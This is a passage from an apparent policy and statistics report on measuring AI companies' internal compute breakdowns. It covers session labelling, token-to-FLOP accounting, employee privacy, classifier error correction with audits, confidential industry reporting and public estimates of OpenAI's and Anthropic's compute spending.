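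Job titles are also unreliable as ground-truth labels for single sessions. In an article on how agents are changing work, OpenAI reports that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex. A company that labelled sessions by the user's department would misclassify all of that work.

Anthropic compared its labels with automatic records of whether each session had added or deleted code. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This is a good independent check, but it doesn't test whether the labels correctly identify why the code was changed. Anthropic also warns that agent sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

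METR's tests used a facet with a numerical answer, the time the task would have taken a person without AI. In the study of its own staff, METR compared the model's answers with 34 human estimates, 26 of them from people judging their own transcripts. The model's answers were typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates and were usually too high, partly because the model processed each transcript separately and couldn't detect when a later session undid or restarted the work. A classifier of research stages would have the same limitation.

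In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, METR then worked with about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from outside users. Anthropic chose a sampling period that included a model release so that METR could compare use before and after it. METR compared how long tasks took with different Claude models to Claude's guesses about how long they would have taken without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time.

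METR checked the guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude's estimates correlated with those times, but it gave no figure, and METR was still working on its full analysis. A correlation also wouldn't show whether the estimates were consistently too long or too short. If every guess were three times the real time, the correlation would be perfect, but the estimated speed-up on every task would be three times too high.

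No published test seems to have measured a classifier's precision and recall on a company's internal logs, either for identifying the stage of research or for distinguishing safety work from capabilities work. The most practical test is probably to ask the person who ran the session, within a day or so, to answer the same multiple-choice questions as the classifier. A few hundred answers would give a rough estimate of accuracy for the common categories. For sessions that ran under service accounts, whoever set up the schedule would need to answer.

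### From tokens to FLOP

Once a session has a label, its compute can be estimated at about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, but deciding which tokens to count is difficult.

Suppose an agent calls a model 100 times, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the session. The agent sends the whole session each time, so it sends 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and finally 100,000, which adds up to about 5 million. But serving software can keep a cache, a store of intermediate results for text that the model has already processed. With a perfect cache, the model processes only the 1,000 new tokens in each call, or 100,000 in total. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the two counts give very different results:

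every token sent: 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁶ ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP

new tokens only: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

The first is about 50 times the second. Real caches expire, so the right number is usually between the two, and the company should get it from the serving software instead of adding up the lengths in the agent log. Very long sessions also need the correction for attention.

Output tokens, the unit in OpenAI's studies, are a poor measure of compute. An agent that reads a large codebase and writes a two-line fix produces few output tokens, even though the model does a lot of computation on what it reads. A breakdown by output tokens would understate that kind of work compared with writing long reports.

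Suppose the model processed 2 million tokens in Mira's session, after allowing for the cache, and had 100 billion active parameters. The retraining job held 8 GPUs for 36,000 seconds, and each GPU achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

session: 2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁶ = 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

job: 8 × 36,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The job used nearly 300 times as much compute as the session that launched it. If every experiment at Larkfield worked like this, agents could be choosing the method for all of them while internal inference made up about 0.3% of the combined compute.

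### Counting each computation once

A company can easily count the same work twice. The model that Mira's agent used runs in a serving job, which the scheduler records in GPU-hours, while the agent log records the same computation in tokens. A parent session's token count may already include the tokens its sub-agents used, which also appear in their own logs. Someone might also add the retraining job to the session's total because the agent launched it, even though the job has its own record.

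The simplest rule is to count compute where the machines performed it, and to store who started it as a separate label. For Mira's session, the records would look like this:

| Record | Compute to add, in FLOP | Category | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent, 1.4 million tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | Internal inference | Mira |
| Two sub-agents, 0.6 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | Internal inference | Main agent |
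| Retraining job | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Experimentation | Main agent, with Mira's approval |
| Serving job that ran the model | None, already in the first two rows | Internal inference | Serving team |

To measure the serving job in GPU-hours, the company would take the total from the scheduler and use the agent logs only to divide it among the sessions. Dividing it by tokens alone would be slightly inaccurate, because writing a token usually takes more processor time than reading one.

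With the "started by" column, the company can report both how much compute its agents used and how much was used by the jobs they started. It can also compare experiments designed by people with those designed by AI.

Filling in that column requires a link between the session and the job. If the agent submits jobs through a service account, the scheduler records only the account's name. To provide the link, the agent's software can add the session's number to every job it submits, and any job that launches further jobs can pass the number on. But if the agent writes a script and Mira runs it herself the next morning, the link is lost, and the experiment looks like hers alone.

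Similarly, each request to a model should take its category from the job or session that made it. If an evaluation job sends 10,000 test questions to the company's internal model service, those tokens appear in the service's logs beside Mira's session but belong under evaluation. The service should therefore record which job or session made each request.

### Privacy among colleagues

Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but isn't practical or socially acceptable for humans. However, an agent log also records the employee working with the agent. It shows when they started work, what they didn't understand and how often they corrected the agent.

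Existing studies show how much a company could learn about its staff from agent logs. METR estimated working time by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. Anthropic had Claude rate users' expertise at their task from novice to expert. Both used the results for research, but a manager could use the same methods to rank employees. Staff who expected that might move sensitive questions to a tool the company doesn't log, which would also make the compute breakdown less accurate. A company should rule out using the labels in performance reviews and keep them in a system that managers can't search by employee name.

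Minimum group sizes work badly at this scale. OpenAI's chart of agent success rates left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. That limit is sensible for a large research organisation, but it would hide every team at Larkfield if the company had 300 researchers in 20 teams of 15. A minimum of five would allow a figure about six people on one team, whose colleagues could probably name them. Anyone with exact counts for the company and the other teams could also work out a hidden team's count by subtraction. Differential privacy would add too much noise for most teams' figures to be useful.

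Colleagues also know much more than outsiders do, such as who works on refusals, who was on holiday last week and who writes comments in German. Anthropic's threat model for the 2026 pilot covers only outsiders and explicitly excludes Anthropic's internal use of the tool. A company can't assume that protections designed against outsiders will also work against colleagues.

Repeated reports make it easier to identify individuals. Anthropic argues that combining its studies wouldn't help to identify anyone, because each uses its own random sample and period, but says it would reconsider if it followed the same users over time. A compute breakdown has to be repeated to be useful. If safety sessions fell by 40 in the week one researcher was away, her colleagues could estimate how many she normally ran.

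Project secrets need protection even when nobody's privacy is at stake. Free-text descriptions are the biggest risk, because a new topic cluster about an unannounced product would reveal the product to every employee who could read the report. The company could run the classifier within each restricted project and release only the totals for each fixed category. It could group sessions by topic only for projects that most staff already know about.

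The law limits what a company can do with these logs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, information about an identifiable employee is personal data, even if the company has replaced names with reversible codes. The employer needs a lawful basis for using it, must tell staff what it collects, and must assess the risks before starting any monitoring that is likely to be high-risk. Member states can add their own rules for employee data. California's Consumer Privacy Act also gives employees rights over their personal data at the larger companies it covers.

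Anonymous data falls outside the EU regulation, but the standard for anonymity is hard to meet. Anthropic tests its public releases against three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. Monthly company-wide totals in seven categories could probably meet all three criteria, but a summary of Mira's session would probably fail even without her name, because a colleague could match it to the job her agent submitted that afternoon.

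## From labels to shares of compute

Once every job and agent session has a label, a company can add up the compute under each label to get a breakdown. The result can be badly wrong even if nearly all the labels are right. Some jobs are so large that one wrong label matters, and classifiers often make one kind of mistake more than the opposite kind, so the errors don't cancel out. A company can deal with both problems in five steps:

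1. Weight each label by the job's compute, in whichever unit the breakdown uses (GPU-hours here).
2. Have people check some of the labels.
3. Use those checks to estimate how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake.
4. Correct the shares.
5. Report each share with an interval that shows its uncertainty.

### Large jobs and the audit rule

Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 jobs. Ten of them use 9% of the GPU-hours each, and the other 990 split the remaining 10% equally. If the classifier labels one of the ten large jobs as evaluation when it was pre-training, and gets the other 999 jobs right, its accuracy is 99.9%, but both categories' shares of GPU-hours are off by 9 percentage points. If it instead mislabels only 99 of the small jobs, its accuracy falls to 90.1%, but no category's share is off by more than 1 point.

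Real clusters can be just as lopsided, as the Kalos records showed. In *SAKURAONE*, 76.9% of jobs ran on a single machine but used 1.8% of the GPU time. A classifier could have mislabelled all of these jobs and shifted the breakdown of GPU time by less than 2 percentage points.

This determines which jobs people should check. Imagine that the company checks each job with a probability of 10% and counts every mistake it finds ten times, to stand in for the mistakes it missed. The method is right on average. But a mislabelled job with 9% of the compute would go unnoticed nine times out of ten, and the tenth time it would count as a 90-point error. In general, a mislabelled job with a share w of the compute and a probability π of being checked adds this much variance to the estimate:

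w² × (1 − π) / π

The standard deviation is 27 points for the large job and about 0.03 points for one of the 990 small jobs. If all jobs are equally likely to have the wrong label, a fixed number of checks is most effective when each job's chance of being checked is proportional to its compute, up to a maximum of 100%. The large jobs here are about 900 times the size of the small ones, so they reach the maximum first. In practice, this means checking every large job and a random sample of the rest.

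A company has to judge whether a job is large by its GPU-hours, whatever its label. If it checked only the jobs labelled pre-training, it would miss a pre-training job labelled as evaluation.

### Correcting a single share

For the small jobs, the company can correct the total without finding every mistake. It needs the classifier's recall, which statisticians call sensitivity, and its specificity, the share of items outside the category that it correctly leaves out. The observed share of a category combines correct labels with false positives:

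observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier detected training with a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 96.9%. If it labels 30% of the compute as training, the corrected share is 0.269/0.958, or about 28%. If it labels 5% as training, the corrected share is 0.019/0.958, or about 2%. The correction cuts the 5% estimate by more than half because about 98% of the compute isn't training, and the classifier labels 3.1% of that as training.

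Small categories therefore need the correction most, and their growth is easy to underestimate. If the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, the observed share would rise from 5.0% to 6.9%, an increase of only 38%. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, derives the general rule that, when error rates are constant, the difference between two observed shares is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That multiplier is 0.958 here, so dividing the observed rise of 1.9 points by it gives the true rise of 2 points.

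If the observed share were below 3.1%, the correction would give a negative result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the same correction to estimate how often reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points, sets negative results to zero. But a zero can be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied language models that check the work of other AI agents, and on one dataset the checker reported no faults. The paper argues that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people also label some cases. If a company's classifier finds no synthetic data generation, the classifier may be unable to recognise it.

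### How wide the interval should be

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share. Their subject is language models that grade other models' answers, but the mathematics is the same:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed share among n labelled items, θ is the corrected share, a is the sensitivity and b is the specificity. People have checked m₁ items that belong in the category and m₀ that don't. When n is very large, the first term is close to zero, which leaves the uncertainty from the checks.

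With 500 checks of each kind, the corrected 28% has a 95% interval of about 1.2 points either way. The corrected 2% has an interval of about 1.6 points either way, so the true share could be from 0.4% to 3.5%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Under Lee and colleagues' approximate rule for dividing the checks, about 32 would go to items outside the category for every check on an item inside it.

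The formula treats the checks as independent, which they often aren't. If 500 windows of telemetry come from five jobs, the classifier may get all the windows from one job wrong for the same reason. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had a similar problem because it used many pairs of comments from each paper. It drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result. It repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A company could do the same by resampling whole jobs.

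### Several categories at once

With more than two categories, a confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity. It records how the classifier divides up each true category. In this invented example, the percentages are shares of GPU-hours:

| True category | Labelled training | Labelled evaluation | Labelled internal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Evaluation | 0% | 70% | 30% |
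| Internal inference | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Suppose the labels show 54% training, 10% evaluation and 36% internal inference. Writing T, E and I for the true shares, each column of the table gives one equation:

0.9T = 54

0.7E + 0.1I = 10

0.1T + 0.3E + 0.9I = 36

The corrected shares are 60% training, 10% evaluation and 30% internal inference. The evaluation share was also 10% before the correction, but only because the 3 points of evaluation mislabeled as internal inference happened to equal the 3 points of other work mislabeled as evaluation. If internal inference grew, these errors would no longer cancel out.

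Lee and colleagues simulated this correction with 1,000 conference papers in six grades, from strong reject to strong accept. Of these, 250 were true "weak accepts". The raw labels gave an average count of 312, which the correction reduced to 265. This removed most of the bias but made the standard error about five times as large.

Metric 12's seven categories would need a 49-cell matrix, and people would have to check enough examples of every category to fill it in. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories first. Merging is also the only option if the classifier treats two categories identically, because the equations then have no unique solution. A telemetry classifier would probably have this problem with evaluation and internal inference.

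### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction works even if the checked items contain a different mix of categories from the data, as long as the classifier's error rates within each category are the same in both. Those rates can easily differ, because Rahman and Tajdari measured their error rates on short, controlled runs, and an AI company's inference jobs could look more like training than the inference jobs in those runs did. If the false-positive rate on the company's jobs were 5% instead of 3.1%, an observed training share of 5% could consist entirely of false positives.

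Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models mark biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's estimated deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

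The correction made things worse because Mistral Large was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this number, so a low value magnifies any mismatch. A company could make the same mistake by measuring its classifier's error rates on a team with descriptive job names and then comparing that team with one that uses vague names like "test2".

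Fiedler recommends publishing this number for each group, along with an interval for the difference between groups. His mathematics example shows that a shared correction can mislead even when the intervals for the difference include zero. In that example, the correction showed a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

### Combining machine labels with a random audit

If people are going to check a random sample anyway, the company could use the human labels alone, which can be better than the correction above. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None judged well enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini judged well enough.

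Prediction-powered inference uses both sets of labels and needs no confusion matrix. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the share according to the machine and subtract the machine's average error in the human-checked sample:

estimated share = machine share − average of (machine label − human label)

Each label is 1 for items in the category and 0 for the rest. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". It requires no assumptions about how the classifier works, but in its basic form the checked items must be a random sample of the data.

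In the earlier example, the classifier labels 30% of the 990 small jobs, here assumed to be all the same size, as evaluation. People check 100 of them at random and find 8 that it wrongly labelled as evaluation and 3 evaluations that it missed. The classifier overstates the share in this sample by 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 25%. The 95% interval is about 6 points either way, compared with about 8 for human labels alone. Since the small jobs use only a tenth of the GPU-hours, evaluation in small jobs makes up 2.5% of all compute, give or take 0.6 points. The 10 large jobs add no sampling error because people have already checked all of them.

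On these figures, 110 checks are enough for a fairly precise breakdown. That supports Chan and colleagues' view that companies could track compute shares relatively easily, at least on clusters where a few jobs use most of the compute.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a strictly lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction when the audit is a random sample of the same data. The original version of prediction-powered inference can still do worse than human labels alone if the classifier is poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the machine labels get. In Fiedler's biology test, where the classifier was very weak, *PPI++* correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 points that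 excluded the true lead of 4.8.

Design-based supervised learning suits the audit rule better, because items can have different chances of being checked. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, require only that the company knows each item's chance and that no chance is zero. In its simplest form, the method gives each checked job this value:

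machine label + (human label − machine label) / chance of being checked

Unchecked jobs keep their machine label. The company multiplies each job's value by its share of the compute and adds up the results. A large job has a 100% chance of being checked, so its value is the human label. For a small job with a 10% chance, any error found counts ten times. This does little harm because each small job has so little weight, whereas the same arithmetic gave absurd results for a large job with a 10% chance.

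Egami and colleagues also show the risk of skipping the audit. In a simulation with 90% accurate labels, 95% intervals calculated from the machine labels alone contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method raised this to about 95%. It also kept bias low and its intervals reliable in tests on 18 real datasets.

Staff can check more of the jobs that are hard to classify, provided they set and record each job's chance of being checked beforehand. *Large Language Model Hacking* describes a related method that accounts for such targeted checking. If staff instead picked whichever jobs looked suspicious and treated them as a random sample, they would overestimate the error rate.

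All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where they also contain errors. For a compute breakdown, two people could independently label some of the same jobs. If they often disagreed, the company would probably need to revise its category definitions, since a statistical correction can't fix that problem.

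### Compute that privacy rules hide

Minimum group sizes and restricted projects leave some compute without a published category. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 7,399 jobs on a shared GPU cluster, has a similar gap. Its table of GPU time by department omits departments with 0.5% or less, so the listed shares add up to 98.3%. Those departments were omitted because they were small, not to protect privacy, and the missing 1.7% is small enough to ignore.

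The gap could be larger at an AI company, and the missing work is unlikely to resemble the rest. Small groups include secret projects and service accounts that run many agents, so leaving them out might remove a disproportionate share of internal inference. Suppose internal inference takes 10% of compute, but 3 of those 10 percentage points belong to groups too small to publish. If the company drops those groups and rescales the rest to 100%, it will report internal inference as 7.2%. If it instead reports 7% internal inference and 3% "withheld", readers know that the true figure is between 7% and 10%.

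The gap is easy to calculate because the scheduler records the total. "Withheld" should be separate from "other", which is for work that fits no category, and from "unclear", which is for work the classifier couldn't place. "Withheld" should also combine several groups, because a total for only one would reveal that group's compute.

Withheld compute can also create false trends. If a team grows from four people to six and the minimum is five, its hours move from "withheld" to "internal inference" even if its use of agents stays the same. If internal inference rises from 7% to 9% while withheld compute falls from 3% to 1%, the only thing that changed could be the size of a few teams.

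### Comparing one period with the next

An audit also goes out of date. National statistics offices face this problem because they often lack the resources to label new data by hand in every period. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways for them to reuse an old audit.

If 80% of the jobs labelled as evaluation in the audit really were evaluations, the calibration estimator applies that 80% to later periods too. But the percentage depends on how common evaluations are, so it changes when the mix of work changes. If the classifier is right at most 90% of the time in each category and the true share of evaluations rises by 10 percentage points, the calibration estimator misses at least 3.6 of those points, however large the audit was. The alternative, a correction based on sensitivity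 and specificity, has only a small bias, which shrinks as the audit grows, provided the error rates stay constant.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference also becomes biased when the mix changes after the audit. A company that audits a fresh random sample every quarter can therefore use prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised learning. If the audit is old, the sensitivity and specificity correction is safer, because the mix can change within a few months, as it did on SAKURAONE.

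On SAKURAONE, 13.6% of the jobs on 17–32 machines ran for more than a week. A company should divide a long job's GPU-hours between the periods in which it ran. Assigning them all to the start date could overstate training in one quarter and understate it in the next.

Even with a fresh audit, small changes may be noise. If evaluation's share has a margin of error of 0.6 points in each of two quarters, the difference between the quarters has a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

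Replacing the classifier can produce a much larger false change. In this invented example, the old version finds 70% of internal inference and the new one finds 95%. Both have a specificity of 98%.

| Quarter | True share | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 8.8% | Not run |
| Second | 10% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Third | 12% | Not run | 13.2% |

If the company had only switched versions after the second quarter, internal inference would have seemed to rise by half, from 8.8% to 13.2%, when the true rise was a fifth. Because the company ran both versions on the second quarter's records, readers can see that 2.5 percentage points of the apparent rise came from the switch and 1.9 from a change in use.

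To relabel an overlap period like this, a company could:

1. Keep the old version in working order, with the same model, instructions and category definitions.
2. Run both versions on all the jobs and sessions from one period.
3. Compare the two sets of labels, weighted by compute, to see which categories gained hours from which.
4. Have people check random samples of the small jobs on which the versions disagree and those on which they agree, since both can be wrong. The large jobs already have human labels.
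5. Publish both results for that period and start a new series from there.

Correcting each version's figures with its own error rates is a better way to make them comparable than multiplying all the older figures by 11.3/8.8, or 1.28. Correction gives 10% for both versions in the second quarter. The multiplier would work only while the true share stayed near 10%. At a true share of 2%, the old version would give 3.4% and the new one 3.9%, a ratio of about 1.15.

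New categories cause the same kind of break. If a company adds "synthetic data generation", post-training may seem to shrink. When the new category lies entirely inside an old one, the company can add the two together to continue the old series. If the new category takes hours from several old ones, the company has to relabel jobs from the overlap period under both lists. Topic clusters change with every new grouping, so a company should assign their contents to a fixed list of categories before comparing periods.

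Relabelling is possible only while the records and the old classifier still exist. A company that deletes its agent logs after 30 days has to run the new version on them within that time. If the old classifier depends on another company's model, that company may retire the model before the relabelling is done.

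## Reporting the breakdown and checking it from outside

A company that has measured its compute breakdown will probably want to keep it secret. Chan and colleagues rate the figures as highly sensitive because they would show rivals how much compute the company has and how productive its research is. Many leading AI companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. But a breakdown that outsiders can't see or check won't settle arguments about how far AI has automated research.

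### What outsiders want to know

One such argument began in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI R&D had sped up over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, because a company with faster researchers would also buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which "labour" includes work by both people and AI:

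software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If R&D compute quadruples and labour stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, but that total includes serving customers. First-half revenue grew about 14-fold in a year, according to Parekh's *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (2026), so serving customers may have taken most of the new compute. The dispute depends on how much went to R&D, which a breakdown would show.

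Protecting people's conversations doesn't protect this kind of secret. Clio's minimum group sizes and the noise in differential privacy stop readers from learning about an individual, but they can leave the company-wide totals that a rival wants almost exact. Conversely, a company that showed its totals only to an auditor could still expose its staff if it also gave the auditor a table of agent sessions for each small team.

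Publishing percentages without amounts conceals less about spending than it used to. Anthropic filed a public prospectus in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of that year. If Anthropic had also said that internal inference took 10% of this spending (an invented figure), anyone could work out that it cost about $900 million.

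A company could instead report a coarser figure, compute's share of total R&D spending (including salaries). Chan and colleagues rate this figure as only moderately sensitive and expect companies to calculate it easily from their accounts. But it also rises when a company pays more for chips or launches a bigger training run, so it is a weaker sign of automation.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements, one of which is how a company allocates its compute, and includes a snapshot of all three from inside Anthropic. The snapshot is a good reason to doubt that secrecy rules out every kind of public breakdown, although a company can publish one snapshot and decline to publish the next.

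### Hiding a company in an industry total

Chan and colleagues advise governments to develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They name the distribution of compute as one of four promising metrics to report. An industry total would hide each company's figure only if enough companies of similar size took part.

Suppose three companies use 100, 30 and 20 units of compute for internal inference, and a government publishes the total of 150. Any two companies that pool their figures can subtract them from 150 to get the third company's. Even without a partner, the company that used 30 knows that the other two used 120 between them. If public estimates put the smallest company at 10 to 30, it can work out that the largest used 90 to 110.

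Publishing only the industry's percentage can still reveal one company's share to the others. For example, two companies could pool their figures and find that they spent $3 billion of their combined $30 billion compute budget on internal inference. The third company's prospectus might show that it spent $10 billion on compute. If the published share for all three is 12%, they spent $4.8 billion of their $40 billion on internal inference, so the third company spent $1.8 billion, or 18% of its compute budget. A median would be even worse, because with three companies the median is one company's exact figure.

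More participants would help, but there aren't many to recruit. Epoch AI describes five labs as the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. With five companies, four would have to collude to calculate the fifth's figure exactly, though the largest company's figure would still be fairly easy to estimate. Adding enough noise to hide one of the five companies' figures would probably hide the trend as well.

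With secure aggregation, the companies could compute a total without showing their individual figures to the government or to each other, so no collector could leak or misuse those figures. A company could still subtract its own figure from the published total to learn the combined figure for the others. It could also submit a false number, which encryption would make harder to notice. An auditor could approve each company's figure before the company encrypts it.

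An industry total also hides differences between companies that a government might care about. If three equally large companies each devote 10% of their compute to internal inference, and one then raises its share to 25%, the industry's share rises to 15%. The government could not tell from the total whether one company had changed a lot or all three had changed a little. Confidential reports from each company would be more useful to regulators, who could then publish the total for everyone else.

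The companies would also need to agree on definitions, such as which category synthetic data generation belongs in. Chan and colleagues warn that combining or comparing figures could mislead people unless companies measure them in a standard way.

### What a cloud provider can see

A government could also get information from the companies that rent out the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these compute providers already hold most of what they need to determine the type of a customer's workload, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it used. The paper proposes that providers keep records, verify some of what customers report, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules.

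At a minimum, providers have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Bills alone can put an upper limit on the size of a training run. For example, a customer that rents 20,000 GPUs for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can perform at most about 10²⁶ FLOP. If the hardware readings imply 35% utilisation, the estimate falls to about 3.6 × 10²⁵. The provider doesn't have to read the customer's code, data or model weights to work this out.

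Heim and colleagues caution that a provider can't currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular evaluation, without direct access to its code and data. They hope that confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments, will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else. They also list classification methods that withstand deliberate evasion as an unsolved problem and worry that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight.

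Later tests of telemetry classifiers support the main technical claim, at least for short, controlled runs. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because a provider might record the long generation phases as inference.

A compute breakdown also has to separate evaluation, internal inference and external deployment. A cloud provider might use network traffic to identify the machines that serve customers, but it would struggle to tell a researcher's agent from an evaluation. So cloud records could show that a company had understated its training compute by half, but not that it had moved agent work into a different inference category.

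No single provider sees all of a developer's compute use, either. According to Parekh, Anthropic's prospectus lists about $800 billion of compute commitments to several partners, including about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips through Broadcom and about $115 billion with Google Cloud. A regulator would have to combine records from all of them, and a leased system may have no outside operator who keeps usage records.

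Companies that own their machines are the hardest case. Heim and colleagues deliberately include them, naming Meta as an example, because otherwise a company could escape the rules by calling its use internal. But such a company would be keeping records on itself, so the records would no longer be an independent check. More companies may end up in this position. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres.

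The legal basis for the proposal has also weakened. Heim and colleagues' main case study was a US executive order that called for cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Estimating OpenAI's breakdown from public evidence

Epoch AI had no internal labels, so it used press reports to estimate how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company distinguished research from training, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion for R&D.

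It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, meaning those that directly produced the released versions of models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it used the size of the computing cluster, the length of the run and the rental price:

| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip per hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

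Values near the middle, such as 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour, give about $370 million. The result ranges from $130 million with all three low values to $1.2 billion with all three high ones. The number of chips was based partly on Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

For other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. Denain and Wu give the formula that they used in their follow-up:

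cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Running 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s costs about $22 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took one to five times that many FLOP.

| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Approximate spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
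| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The finding that final runs were a small part of R&D seems solid. Even the $1.2 billion figure for GPT-4.5 would be less than a quarter of the $5 billion R&D total. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D would come to $6 billion, and the share for final runs would be smaller.

The $1.8 billion inference figure is less certain. The spending reports came from documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI considers the totals plausible, since OpenAI made about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and reportedly lost a lot of money. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

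In March 2026, Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Much of MiniMax's figure depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers rented compute but not the hardware it owned and used for R&D, so its true share was probably lower.

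The R&D share of OpenAI's compute spending is harder to estimate for 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. In its work on chip users, Epoch AI says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. On these figures, R&D would be just over half of compute spending, down from about three quarters. That fall is plausible for a company with a growing number of customers, but the two figures may use different definitions, and one is a projection.

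Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would reveal their spending when they went public. Anthropic's prospectus has provided better totals. It also confirms some of the leaked figures that outsiders had used. Epoch AI had relied on reports that Anthropic projected $4.5 billion of revenue for 2025, and the filing gives $4.6 billion. The projection was easy to get right because it dated from December 2025. The close match supports using leaked totals more than it supports using leaked breakdowns.

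Even exact totals can't replace labels. According to Parekh, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio could have fallen because serving each customer became cheaper, because customers paid more, or because R&D took a smaller share, and each explanation implies a different breakdown.

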